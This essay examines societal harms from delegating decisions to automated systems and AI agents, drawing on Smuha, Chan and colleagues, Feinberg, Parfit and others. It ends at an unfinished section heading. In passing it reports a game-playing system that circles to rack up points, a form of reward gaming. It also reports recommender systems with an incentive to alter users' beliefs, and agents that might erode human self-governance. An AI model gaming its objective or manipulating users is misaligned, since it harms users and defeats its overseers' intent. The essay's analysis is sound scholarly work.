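# Societal harms from delegating decisions to automated systems, and how they differ from harms to individuals

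## What delegation is, and three levels at which it can do harm

Delegating a decision to an automated system means letting the system make, or in practice settle, a decision that a person or institution would otherwise make. Banks let software block suspicious payments, welfare offices let it assess claims, and people have begun to give whole errands to AI agents. Those who delegate usually have a good reason. The system is faster, cheaper or more accurate than a clerk, and they usually get what they wanted.

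Researchers who study the societal harms of delegation look at the combined effects of many individually sensible decisions to delegate. These decisions might cause a society to lose skills it later needs, depend on systems it cannot control, or lose the ability to check how decisions are made. Scholars disagree about whether this is happening, and about whether it would be a distinct kind of harm or simply a lot of ordinary harm. To understand either dispute, one needs to know what counts as delegation, which comes in degrees, and what counts as harm.

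### Degrees of delegation

A taxi driver who has worked in the same town for twenty years glances at the route on her navigation app, remembers that the bridge is slow on Fridays, and goes another way. She uses the app for advice but makes the decision herself. A tourist in a hire car with the same app takes every turn it shows him. He could refuse but almost never does, so the app has in effect chosen the route. How much a person delegates depends on the habits and pressures around the software, so an outsider learns little from an organisation's assurance that "a human takes the final decision".

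The legal scholar Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, makes this point about public officials. Governments often describe the output of their systems as merely informative. She does not find this reassuring, because in an office with a large backlog, reviewing each output thoroughly only causes delay, and the official may lack the knowledge to judge it anyway. She gives no figures for how often officials overrule a system, so we can't tell from her remark how strong the pressure to accept its output is.

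A system decides outright when its output takes effect before anyone has looked at it. An everyday example is the spam filter, which moves a message to the junk folder without anyone checking its classification first, though the recipient can still recover the message later.

An AI agent goes further, because it uses tools to carry out a task of several steps with little human direction. Suppose someone asks an agent to arrange a weekend in Lisbon for under 600 euros. The agent searches for flights, compares hotels, pays, enters the times in a calendar and rebooks when the airline cancels. It makes perhaps forty decisions to carry out the user's one, and the user will never hear about most of them.

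For this last step Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer a finer analysis. They decline to define agency as something that a system either has or lacks, and name four characteristics that increase it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it;
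- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long horizon.

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and returns the review, so the user no longer has to say which papers are relevant, but also loses the ability to do so.

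The four characteristics show that delegation has more than one dimension. A spam filter has a very direct impact but does no planning. Factory robots, an example from Chan and colleagues, run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, so they have autonomy without agency. An agent mostly adds underspecification and planning, because the user lets it choose the means as well as make the decision. That freedom is a large part of an agent's value, since it can find solutions that people miss. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, for example, its 37th move looked confusing. The same freedom is a drawback when the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the real one. A system trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners left the track and circled indefinitely, scoring highly without finishing the race.

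### Harm as a setback to an interest

Much of the legal writing on harm starts from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg treats harm as the invasion of an interest, and says that a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. A strong wish is not enough. A football fan who has placed no bet ordinarily has no interest in the result, however badly he wants his team to win. Sympathy is not enough either. Someone who pities a stranger hit by a car is unhappy on the stranger's behalf, but his own interests are intact. By the same reasoning, a citizen who merely dislikes the thought of automated government has not yet been harmed by it, and would have to show what he stands to lose.

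But he would not have to show that he has suffered. In *Taming the Beast*, a review of Feinberg's 1984 book *Harm to Others*, Henberg mentions damage to a person's reputation that the person never learns about. The case is relevant here because many people subject to an automated decision never find out that a system was involved.

Plenty of things set back people's interests without anyone doing wrong. An earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense of the word, as Feinberg grants, but not in the usual legal sense, which requires a human being to invade the interest. In his 1984 book, he narrowed the term further for the purposes of the criminal law, counting only setbacks that are also wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes his definition of a harm as a set-back interest that is "the consequence of wrongful acts or omissions by others". Henberg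 explains that "wrongful" here means violating the victim's rights in a morally indefensible way. The restriction is sensible for Feinberg's question, which was what a state may punish. In a case from *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, a lover falls out of love. This can change the other person's life for the worse, but no court should get involved.

Whether a harm has to be wrongful matters a great deal for delegation. Suppose that ten thousand firms hand the same task to software, each for a good reason and without breaching anyone's rights, and that within a generation nobody in the country can do the task unaided. Because nobody committed a wrong, the loss of this skill counts as a harm only if harms need not be wrongful. The narrower definition could still cover the loss as an "omission" if a regulator saw it coming and did nothing, but only if the regulator had a duty to act, which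 is often in doubt. The wider definition, a setback to an interest, seems better for finding out what people lose through delegation. Wrongfulness can then be considered when deciding whom to hold responsible.

However "wrongful" is understood, the definition has a weakness, because it explains harm through interests, and what is in a person's interest is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the main candidates: the fulfilment of desires, pleasant experience, or a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. The choice among them matters for delegation. The tourist who happily lets an app navigate for the rest of his life has lost nothing if only his desires count, but he has lost something if the list includes developing one's abilities, as one version does. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, proposed instead that to harm a person is to diminish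 his prospects. This account fits dependence on a system rather well, since the dependent person has fewer options left, but it has trouble explaining why inflicting pain is harmful when the victim's options are unchanged.

### One benefits office, three levels

Smuha keeps "wrongful" in her definition and counts the breach of a right as a setback. She sorts harms by whose interest they set back. Individual harm sets back an interest of an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of similar harms to the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large, one that in her view goes "over and above the sum of individual interests".

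One of her examples is public administration, including the allocation of welfare benefits. An invented case from that field shows how the levels differ. A welfare office uses a system to assess claims for a low-income benefit. The law counts wages in the month the claimant earned them, but the system's developers had it count them in the month the employer paid them. A cleaner whose employer pays her February wages late, with her March wages, appears to have earned double in March. The system recommends refusing her 400 euros, and an official with sixty files on his desk confirms the refusal.

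The cleaner has suffered an individual harm, which is wrongful because the law entitled her to the money. Three thousand other claimants whose employers pay late have been refused in the same way. Only the error connects them, and their losses add up to a collective harm of roughly 1.2 million euros. A court could largely repair both harms by ordering the office to repay everybody with interest.

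Meanwhile, a public office has for months applied a rule that no parliament passed, and the official who signed the letters could not have explained why the claims failed. People who have never claimed a benefit also have a stake in an administration that follows the law and can give its reasons. Smuha compares this to the courts, whose integrity matters even to people who never set foot in one. On her account, the damage to this shared interest is the societal harm, and the repayments do not repair it.

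Reversing the error makes the separation clearer. Suppose the system counts too little income and pays three thousand people money they are not legally entitled to. No claimant has a complaint and each taxpayer loses a few cents, but the office is still applying a rule that no parliament passed. A person can also be harmed without harm to the public. Suppose a clerk misreads one payslip, the claimant appeals, and the office corrects the decision within a week. The claimant was harmed for a week, but the public's interest in lawful administration was not, because an appeal that works is part of lawful administration.

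A sceptic can reply that the public's interest in lawful administration is just each citizen's interest in not being treated as the cleaner was. There is serious dispute about whether societal harm is just harm to individuals in this way, but we can use the three levels to sort cases whichever side is right.

A more immediate difficulty is deciding which interests belong to society. Smuha acknowledges that EU law does not define them, and points to the values listed in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which include democracy, equality and the rule of law. These values clearly cover society's interest in lawful benefits decisions. The list does not include a population's practical skills or a country's independence from its software suppliers, so anyone who calls the loss of either a societal harm has to argue separately that society has a stake in it.

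### Which features are essential

Smuha notes several features that her cases of societal harm share, which raises the question of whether a harm must have each one to be societal.

Her claim that societal harm reaches people who were never subject to the system comes closest to stating a necessary condition, but it is not quite right. If a system assessed every resident's income tax by a secret, unlawful rule, the harm would plainly be societal even though no resident was outside the system. The definition requires that people hold the interest whether or not the system ever deals with them.

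Societal harm often, though not always, appears long after a system comes into use, according to Smuha. Another of her examples is the manipulation of voters through targeted messages, and if that swings an election, the harm occurs on election day. In the benefits office, the departure from the law begins with the first refusal, and only its discovery comes late. Smuha connects the delay with how hard such harm is to see, compared with an oil spill or a burning forest. But slow harm and hidden harm are different problems, because a harm that grows slowly leaves time to act, while a hidden one may be complete before anyone thinks of acting.

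Smuha writes that societal harm is "typically" accumulative, the term philosophers use when many acts do damage together although each alone is harmless or nearly so. Pollution is the standard example. The qualifier "typically" seems right, because repetition is necessary to harm some interests but not others. Society loses nothing when one bookkeeper forgets how to reconcile accounts by hand, but a single procurement contract can put a faulty rule into every benefits office in a country at once.

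Societal harm often has many causes, which leads to what political theorists call the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that no one of them can be held responsible. Smuha finds the problem at three levels: the components of a system interact, different people within an organisation contribute to how it uses the system, and whole networks of organisations deploy the same application. In the benefits office, tracing responsibility would mean looking at the supplier who coded the income rule, the agency that delivered the wage data, the manager who set the daily quota and the official who signed. But a minister who knowingly ordered the office to use an unlawful system would do the same damage alone. Many people also contribute to plenty of harms to one person, so having many causes does not distinguish societal harm from individual harm.

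She adds that each of her cases also contains an individual harm, usually with its own legal remedy, though the overpaying benefits system shows that this harm can be almost absent. She also says that the societal part fits awkwardly into the language of human rights, but she cites the Dutch *Urgenda* case of 2019, in which claimants successfully used individual human rights to tackle a societal problem. Her worry is more practical, that the person with the remedy may not know that anything happened, may find the loss too small to be worth a lawsuit, or may have agreed to the practice in exchange for some service. She therefore wants the law to add remedies that do not depend on an injured individual bringing a claim.

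So whether a harm is societal depends only on whose interest is harmed. Delay, repetition and the involvement of many people explain why societal harm is hard to notice and hard to blame on anyone, but they are neither necessary nor, even together, sufficient for a harm to be societal.

### Four ideas that are easy to confuse with it

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than the one who made the choice. For example, a delivery firm lets software plan its routes, and the software finds a short cut that sends vans down a narrow street at five in the morning. The noise is an externality because it disturbs the residents and not the firm. It harms twelve identifiable households but not society at large. Many societal harms are also externalities, but a cost can be an externality whether or not it damages an interest that society shares.

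A harm can also affect many people without being societal. If a bank's automated billing overcharges two million customers by three euros each, the bank can repay each of them. This is a large collective harm, but it would become societal only if it also damaged a shared interest, such as having a payment system that people can rely on.

A failure is systemic when the damage spreads through connected parts. Suppose an airline's crew-scheduling software fails for an hour, leaving pilots in the wrong cities and causing cancellations across the network for two days. The passengers suffer individual harms and the airline takes a loss, but once flights resume on the third day, no interest of society is worse off than before.

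The idea of structural risk comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They argue that discussions of AI risk had divided it into misuse and accidents, and that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the technology or a system malfunctions. They use a structural perspective to examine how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions, and how those in turn shape what people do with the technology. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped cause and widen the war even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

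A war of that kind harms whole societies, but structural causes can also lead to the harm of a single person, as another of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples shows. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. "Structural" describes a kind of cause and "societal" a kind of interest, so a case can have either without the other. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary, notes that "structural risk" can also mean a category of risks in which structural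 causes are especially important, but that this category has vague boundaries.

### From automated decisions to agents

Smuha wrote about systems that classify, target and recommend. Chan and colleagues examined the question for systems that pursue goals over many steps, and two of the harms they anticipate directly concern delegation.

They call a harm systemic when it is "pervasively embedded in society" (a different use of the word from the airline's) and delayed when its cause does not have an immediate impact. Low-stakes decisions can produce such harms because actions that each look inconsequential can together be destructive and hard to repair. Their example is a single rent-setting algorithm that, according to 2022 reporting, might have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. They also point to recommendation systems on social media. Training such a system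 to maximise a measure like engagement over a long period gives it an incentive to change what users want or believe, since altered users may be easier to keep engaged. They acknowledge evidence on both sides of whether social media has polarised politics or damaged mental health.

In Smuha's terms, these cases do not clearly belong on the societal level. Chan and colleagues define systemic, delayed harms by their effect on groups of people and their timing. Higher rents primarily mean that a very large number of tenants each pay more, which is a collective harm that appears late and is hard to trace.

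Their other category fits her definition much better. They define collective self-governance as the capacity for, and the ongoing act of, deciding together how to govern a community, whether a village or a state. They describe two ways of losing it. First, people can lose power altogether. This might happen in one step, for instance if a society lets a system set tax policy, or gradually, as separate groups each hand over one more central function because they benefit from doing so. The collective risk may be real but seem too small to any single group to worry about. Second, power can become concentrated among a few people. They use sociologists Burrell and Fourcade's term "coding elite" for the developers, executives, investors and professors who control widely used algorithms. More capable agents would let this elite use its systems for tasks they could not do in 2023, such as running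 a business.

Agents pose a particular problem in this argument because they are so hard to question. Chan and colleagues adopt the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that self-governance requires people to understand the reasons for decisions, and that consent loses its moral force when they cannot. An official can at least try to explain a single refusal of benefits. But an agent that has followed a plan for months has made a long series of interdependent decisions, and explaining any one of them may reveal little about the plan.

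These were all predictions, and the paper does not measure any loss of self-governance. Chan and colleagues say that handing over such power is not inevitable and would result from collective human decisions. They also took seriously the objection that deployed AI systems often do not work, which should deter buyers, but answered that hype and investment would outweigh the failures. Agents have since become ordinary commercial products, as the paper forecast, but its forecast about self-governance remains untested.

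Some critics object to the word "agent" because they think it excuses the people who build and buy these systems. Chan and colleagues reply that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and nobody concludes from this that the employee was a mere instrument. This analogy works well for one firm and its agent, but it is less useful for the harm Chan and colleagues fear most, a gradual shift of power in which thousands of firms and offices have each chosen their agents with reasonable care.

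## Whether societal harm is anything more than harm to persons

The sceptic who saw only citizens' own interests at stake in the benefits office was defending reductionism, the view that every societal harm consists wholly of harms to persons, present or future. The argument for it is short:

1. A harm is a setback to an interest.
2. Only a being with a welfare, whose life can go better or worse for it, has interests.
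3. Neither a society nor any other group is such a being.
4. So every harm is a harm to individual beings, which for the decisions of banks and welfare offices means persons.

The argument starts from Feinberg's definition. To link harm to welfare, a reductionist can borrow from McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi (2025). In *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, they begin with needs and use a grammatical test. Under a bylaw, the noise may need to stay below 80 decibels, but nobody would say that the noise has a need to do so. A man who needs to eat more oily fish, however, does have a need to eat it. They conclude that only things with needs of their own have a good of their own and can suffer harm, which includes all organisms, even plants, but nothing inanimate.

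The test doesn't settle the matter for societies. "The country has a need for trained nurses" is ordinary English. A reductionist will call the sentence shorthand for the needs of patients and may be right, but the grammar doesn't show that. McLeod and colleagues also deny that harms are the same as setbacks to interests, so anyone who uses their account has to restate the argument in terms of needs.

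Many reductionists have a deeper reason for their view, normative individualism, which holds that only individuals can ultimately justify a moral demand and that a justification must take account of every individual the action affects. This leaves room for unselfish concerns, since individuals care about their families, their neighbours and causes that will outlive them. Utilitarians, Kantians and social contract theorists disagree about how to weigh individuals' claims, but they mostly start from those claims. The view is appealing when a government demands a sacrifice for the good of the nation. If no member of the nation, now or later, is better off for it, the government has nobody to whom it can justify the demand.

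The philosopher John Broome gave the idea a more exact form, the principle of personal good. Two options are equally good if they are equally good for each person, and one is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Broome (1992) connects this principle with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the principle holds for uncertain prospects as well as certain outcomes, and both personal and general good obey the standard axioms of expected utility, then general good is a sum of individual utilities. In *Utilitarianism and expected utility*, Broome (1987) asks how far this result supports utilitarianism and what it implies about equality. If general good is a sum of individual utilities, there is no societal harm beyond the harm to individuals.

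People who call societal harm distinct may be making any of three claims. The first, about value, is that societal harm includes something bad beyond all the losses to individual people. The second, about causation, is that examining one decision or one victim can't reveal how the harm comes about. The third, about remedy, is that the law needs tools other than lawsuits by injured people. Only the first contradicts reductionism, the view that societal harm is nothing more than harm to persons. Someone who thinks a traffic jam is nothing but delayed drivers can still explain it by how the cars interact, and can still prefer a road toll to lawsuits between drivers.

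### Goods that nobody can have alone

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued that some goods are irreducibly social. *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba, 2010) contrasts these with ordinary public goods such as clean air and national defence. Nobody can enjoy those without the neighbours enjoying them too, but an economist could still work out their value from each person's separate satisfaction. A sentence, by contrast, has a meaning only because a language already exists, and that language is not the sum of the sentences people have spoken in it. Taylor thought that a culture makes action possible in the same way, and that anyone who values action must therefore value the culture.

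He also rejected the idea that a culture is only a means to satisfactions that people might have got in other ways. Rothfork's course notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, illustrate this with physics, music and sport. People learn what these are worth by spending years on them, which also changes what they value. Taylor thought such cultures deserve support "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

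The practice of giving reasons in public may be a good of this kind. When an official explains to the cleaner why her claim failed, the explanation counts as a justification only because officials, judges and claimants share some idea of what one is. If software wrote all the letters and nobody read them closely, people might in time lose the ability to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and counting the missing explanations would not measure that loss.

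The political theorist Chandran Kukathas replied to Taylor that a thing can be valuable only if it is valuable to someone, and that a group has no concerns apart from those of its members. Keba doubts that this reply works, because Taylor argued that we cannot understand the value of some goods to individuals by studying those individuals in isolation, and never claimed that groups enjoy goods independently of their members. Hoipkemier (2018) uses the same idea to define a common good as something good "for us" and not simply for me and for you.

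But if Keba reads Taylor correctly, the reductionist can accept Taylor's argument. A friendship takes two people and can't be divided between them. When it ends, both people have lost something, but the friendship itself is not a third victim. Taylor's argument does defeat a cruder reductionism, which would measure each person's loss separately and add up the results, but it doesn't refute the claim that persons are the only victims.

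Keba also objects that Taylor's argument applies to more than culture. If culture is valuable because action depends on it, then the natural facts on which culture depends are valuable too. Every culture interprets death in its own way, for example, but all of them have to interpret the same biological event. At most, this objection shows that Taylor's argument implies too many things are valuable. Keba concedes that it does not by itself refute the view that some goods cannot be analysed person by person.

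According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, Joseph Raz holds that someone has a right when an aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding others to be under a duty. Raz counts a tolerant society as a collective good. A single resident's interest in living in such a society hardly justifies imposing duties on millions of others, but the interests of all the residents together might, in which case the right belongs to them as a group.

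Interpreters disagree about whether Raz's theory gives collective goods a value of their own. *Group rights and shared interests* finds individualist commitments in his justification of group rights, which treats both stamp collectors and nations as collections of individuals with a common interest. Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) favours this individualist reading, since he held there that anything good is good because of what it contributes, or could contribute, to human life. On that reading, his theory explains why a group may hold a right that no member holds alone. This is a strong argument for giving groups a separate remedy, but it does not support the claim that collective goods have value apart from what they contribute to people's lives.

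### Groups that can act

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit challenge the reductionist's picture of groups more directly. In their account, a group is an agent if it can form beliefs and aims, act on them, and keep them reasonably consistent. States, churches and companies can all do this. The group's attitudes depend on those of its members but can't simply be inferred from them.

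To act at all, a group may have to adopt a position that most of its members reject. Suppose a committee has three members. Anna wants high spending and low taxes, and would borrow to pay for them. Ben wants high spending without borrowing, so he accepts higher taxes. Carla wants low taxes and no borrowing, so she accepts spending cuts. Two of the three support high spending, two support low taxes and two oppose borrowing, but the committee cannot combine all three policies.

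List and Pettit also call such groups persons, because they define a person as something that can take on obligations, honour them and hold others to theirs. A company can do these things. The reductionist can accept all of this and still ask whether anything is good or bad for the company itself, which List and Pettit's theory was not meant to answer. They give groups fewer rights than they give human beings.

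Society at large is also a poor candidate for a group agent, because it has no procedure for making decisions. The state has one, but the state and society can each be harmed without the other. For example, a government that automates its welfare offices may gain power while citizens find it harder to check what it does.

Other theorists hold that groups can have interests without being agents. According to Dwight Newman, a group's interests are whatever makes its life go better as a group, and they differ from the sum of its members' interests. Miodrag Jovanović goes further and holds that a national, linguistic or religious group can have value independent of anyone's well-being.

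These views look less attractive when applied to an ordinary institution. A benefits office might be better off, as an office, with a larger budget and fewer successful appeals. If its interests counted in their own right, closing a redundant office would harm the office, and a minister would have to weigh that harm against the savings. A defender can answer that only groups with worthwhile purposes matter. But a purpose seems to be worthwhile largely because of what it does for people, which supports the reductionist. Jovanović avoids this step but has to accept that a great loss might be a loss to nobody.

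Some lists of AI harms count institutions as victims without addressing whether harm to an institution is more than harm to persons. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) includes justice systems, democratic norms and shared methods of finding the truth among the things that can be harmed. Khan and Prithula checked each category by asking whether some morally important harms would be impossible to express without it, and every category passed. This tests only whether we need the vocabulary. We might need the word "jam" to describe traffic even if a jam is only delayed drivers. Khan and Prithula also report that utilitarianism directly condemns social, cultural and political harm, although utilitarians count only the welfare of individuals.

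### The bystander's interest

Smuha's case for a separate value depends on people the system is never used on. One of her examples is a facial recognition system that discriminates against people of colour. She writes that everyone, whatever their skin colour and whether or not the system ever scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Because this interest differs from the interest in not suffering discrimination oneself, she places society's interest beyond the sum of individual interests and treats societal harm as a type of its own.

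Smuha is right that there are two interests here. A white pensioner has no stake in how well the system recognises his own face, but he may have a real stake in equal treatment. That stake is still his, however. In a country of 17 million people, the reductionist can count the losses of those who suffer discrimination and then add 17 million smaller losses for everyone's interest in equal institutions. There are now many more victims, but they are all persons. Smuha's phrase is true if "the sum" covers only the interests of those whom the system scanned. To show that it is also true when the sum covers everyone, she would need two situations that are equally good for every person, fairness included, but not equally good for society, and none of her examples has this form.

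The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* points out that "the common good" can mean either the interests that people share or the facilities that serve those interests. A public library is part of the common good in the second sense because it serves the common good in the first. Talk of "society's interest" makes this distinction easy to miss. When a faulty automated system damages a facility such as a court or benefits office, the damage matters because of what people needed the facility for, though it is natural to say that society has suffered.

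But the reductionist must also explain what stake a bystander has in the outcome, because one who merely cares about equal treatment is in the position of Feinberg's football fan. Some bystanders have a stake because they may need protection from the same system later, and others because they could lose their standing as equal citizens or their share in governing themselves. McLeod and colleagues offer a stricter test, which counts damage to a citizen's capacity to judge questions of justice or to form a view of a good life as a harm, but excludes mere offence. Under this test, a pensioner would not be harmed if the facial recognition system only shocked him, but he might be if he could no longer find out how his government makes decisions.

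The reductionist therefore has to deny that some supposed societal harms are harms, or defend a broad account of what is good for people. The broad account seems more plausible, since a person who lives under arbitrary officials is worse off even in a year when they leave him alone.

### Ten thousand claimants and one system

Smuha's phrase can also fail if persons are the only victims but what happens to them is worse than the sum of the harms to each. A case with simple numbers can test this possibility.

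Suppose 10,000 people are entitled to a benefit, and each has a 1% risk of being wrongly refused. In one version, separate offices use separate systems, whose errors are independent. In the other, all the offices use the same system, which refuses either everyone or no one.

| | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1% | 1% |
| Expected number of wrongful refusals | 100 | 100 |
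| Usual result | between 80 and 120 refusals | no refusals |
| Chance of no refusals | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of 10,000 refusals | practically zero | 1% |
| Standard deviation of the number | about 10 | about 995 |

An ex ante evaluation is based on each person's prospects before anyone knows the result. If a refusal costs 400 euros, each claimant faces an expected loss of 4 euros under either arrangement, so by the principle of personal good, the shared system is as good as the alternative. Harsanyi's theorem leads to the same conclusion, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the errors are independent.

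Most people will still feel that the shared system is more dangerous, and in practice they will often be right. Suppose that everyone who is refused appeals, and that the tribunal can hear 500 appeals a month. With separate systems, it clears about 100 appeals in six days, and the average wait is three days. If the shared system fails, the tribunal takes twenty months to clear 10,000 appeals, and the average wait is ten months. The expected total waiting time is about 10 person-months with separate systems and 1,000 with the shared one. Each claimant still has a 1% risk of refusal, but a claimant refused by the shared system waits far longer, because everyone else has been refused too. So the shared system is worse by the principle of personal good after all, and we can reach that conclusion without referring to society.

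Other side effects favour the shared system. An error that affects 10,000 people at once is likely to make the news quickly, and one correction may repair it, while a hundred scattered refusals with different causes may never come to light. Whether these benefits outweigh the side effects that count against a shared system depends on the tribunal, the press and the software.

We have to set aside all such effects to reach the philosophical question, and suppose that each refusal costs exactly 400 euros however many people receive one. Ex post evaluation, which ranks the possible final outcomes and then weights them by probability, allows several answers.

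The economist Peter Diamond used a case of this kind against Harsanyi in 1967. Two people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided. One wins and the other loses whether it is simply given to one of them or decided by a coin toss, but Diamond thought the coin toss better because it gives both a chance. His objection doesn't distinguish between the two benefit systems, since every claimant has the same chance under both.

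The two cases do differ in the fairness of their final results, and the shared system is fairer. Broome holds that fairness requires people's claims to be satisfied in proportion to their strength. As *Treating Broome Fairly* explains, whether one person has been treated fairly therefore depends on how others have fared. With separate systems, about a hundred people go without money that their equally entitled neighbours receive, whereas everyone goes without when the shared system fails. Derek Parfit raised a general doubt about such reasoning by asking whether it would be in any way better if everybody suffered a misfortune that made them equally badly off. Broome also helps the reductionist in *Weighing Goods*, because he counts unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. A harm that depends on a comparison between people can then still count as a personal loss.

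Aversion to catastrophe supports the opposite conclusion. Someone might hold that 10,000 refusals are more than a hundred times as bad as 100. If badness rises with the square of the number, the shared system is about 99 times as bad. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980 that this attitude can conflict with a wish to spread risks equally. If one person is certain to suffer a loss and another is safe, exactly one loss occurs. If each instead faces an independent 50% risk, the risks are equal, but there is a one-in-four chance that both will lose, which was impossible before.

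Without the side effects, it is hard to find a reason for aversion to catastrophe. The squaring rule gives almost the same ratio as the tribunal's queue, where total waiting time does grow with the square of the number of appeals. This suggests that the feeling of greater danger comes largely from side effects that the pure case rules out, and that the pure case is no worse under one system than under many. Someone who still insists on the squaring rule rejects Harsanyi's simple sum and the ex ante principle behind it, but she has not identified a victim other than persons, because her formula counts only losses to persons.

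The 1% figure also may not be an objective probability. In a thesis on the separateness of persons, Steuwer argues that morality must consider each person's point of view separately, and defends a theory that discounts a risk only by its objective probability. If the faulty rule is already in the shared software, the system is arguably certain to refuse everyone or certain to refuse no one, and the 1% measures only the office's uncertainty about which. A clerk's random slips, by contrast, may involve objective chance.

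The example does strongly support the claim about causation. An inspector who checked each claimant's risk would find 1% in every file, and could not tell the two arrangements apart without looking at how the errors are connected.

### A lost skill and people not yet born

Suppose a country lets software run its railway network, and the last dispatcher who could do it by hand retires in 2040. The software never fails, and thirty years later a different kind of transport replaces the railway. Was the country harmed by losing a skill it never needed?

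Nobody lost anything ex post, but everybody was slightly worse off ex ante from 2040, like a householder whose fire insurance has lapsed without his knowledge. If there was a 1% chance of a failure costing each of 5 million residents 200 euros, the expected loss was 2 euros per resident, or 10 million euros for the whole country. The country may well have saved more than that on training dispatchers. The loss of protection would itself be a harm on Raz's account of harm as diminished prospects, but not on an account based only on how lives actually turned out.

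Saying that society lost a capability raises the same question, because a society that never needed the capability is no worse off in the end either. Believers in societal interests have to choose between the ex ante and the ex post view just as reductionists do, so the case favors neither side. The exception would be a practice with the kind of worth that Taylor had in mind, one that shaped how people lived and what they admired. Even if nothing ever went wrong, its disappearance would be a loss to the people who might have taken part, many of them not yet born.

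This raises a problem that Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Large social choices affect who meets whom and when they have children, and so who will exist. Suppose that a country hands over its schools, hospitals and courts to automated systems, and that two centuries later its people have good lives but understand and control much less of their world than people there might have otherwise. The choice did not make any of them worse off, because without it other people would have existed instead of them. If harming someone requires making them worse off, the choice harmed none of them.

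Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it is harder for the reductionist to answer than anything in Taylor or List and Pettit. She could redefine harm so that a choice harms people if it brings them into existence below some decent standard. That doesn't cover lives that are good but could have been better. Or she could accept Parfit's view that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the others would have been. Every harm would still be a harm to persons, but an outcome could be bad without being worse for anyone, and so without being a harm.

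Someone who believes in societal interests could reply that a nation keeps its identity while its members change, as some theorists in the debate on group rights hold. The two possible futures contain different people but the same country, so the country seems able to be a victim even when no individual is. This may be the best basis for a claim of distinct value, but it depends on what makes a country worse off. If it is worse off because its inhabitants have poorer lives, calling the country worse off just restates Parfit's comparison. If it is worse off in some other way, such as having less power or not lasting as long, it is not clear why anyone should care about that apart from its effects on the inhabitants.

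The problem also applies to fewer cases than it may seem. The people who will live with most of today's delegated decisions are already alive, and we can tell whether a child now in school ends up worse off by comparing how that child fares with how the same child would have fared otherwise.

### What a reductionist can accept

Most of the features by which Smuha recognises societal harm concern how it is caused. The harm accumulates over many acts, appears late and has many contributors. A reductionist can accept all of these features. For example, someone who believes that polluted air harms only the people who breathe it can also believe that a million cars caused the harm together and that no single driver could have prevented it.

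She also has no reason to insist on individual lawsuits. If an unlawful system costs each of 17 million residents ten cents, nobody will go to court, although the total is 1.7 million euros. A regulator who acts for all of them still protects only persons. The law can even give the right to a group. Haksar (1998), in *Collective rights and the value of groups*, argues that groups have rights which do not reduce to their members' rights, but that individuals' interests may still ultimately justify those rights. Smuha's legal proposals can therefore be justified even if her claim about value is wrong. Conversely, a society could have an interest of its own that the law protects through individual claims, as in the *Urgenda* case.

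The dispute about value matters in practice only where the supposed interest of society differs from the good of its members. Suppose the residents of a country vote, with full information, to let a system decide all benefit claims by rules that no official understands. Payments arrive sooner and there are fewer errors. No one, then or later, is worse off in health, money or contentment. Someone who believes in a distinct societal value can object that the country has given up part of its self-government. A reductionist who counts only health, money and contentment must say there was no harm. But a reductionist who thinks taking part in government is itself good for people can make the same objection, because on that view each resident has lost something.

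## How delegations that are sensible one by one can leave everyone worse off

Many sensible decisions can together leave people much worse off, yet it is hard to say what is wrong with any one of them, since each seems too small to matter. Parfit illustrated this with a case he called the Harmless Torturers. As Nefsky retells it in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a machine gives a victim electric shocks, and each of a thousand people turns its dial up by one notch. No single notch changes the current enough for the victim to feel it, but after a thousand notches he is in agony. Each torturer can say that the victim would have felt the same if he had left the dial alone.

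In a hypothetical country, 4,000 accounting firms each train one junior a year. Juniors learn the trade by doing routine checks. Software can now do those checks, so one firm stops training juniors. The next year the country has 3,999 new accountants instead of 4,000, and nobody notices. If every firm stops, within a generation nobody will be able to tell whether the software is right, yet the partners of each firm can say that the result would have been the same if their firm had kept training juniors.

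### Whether one firm makes a difference

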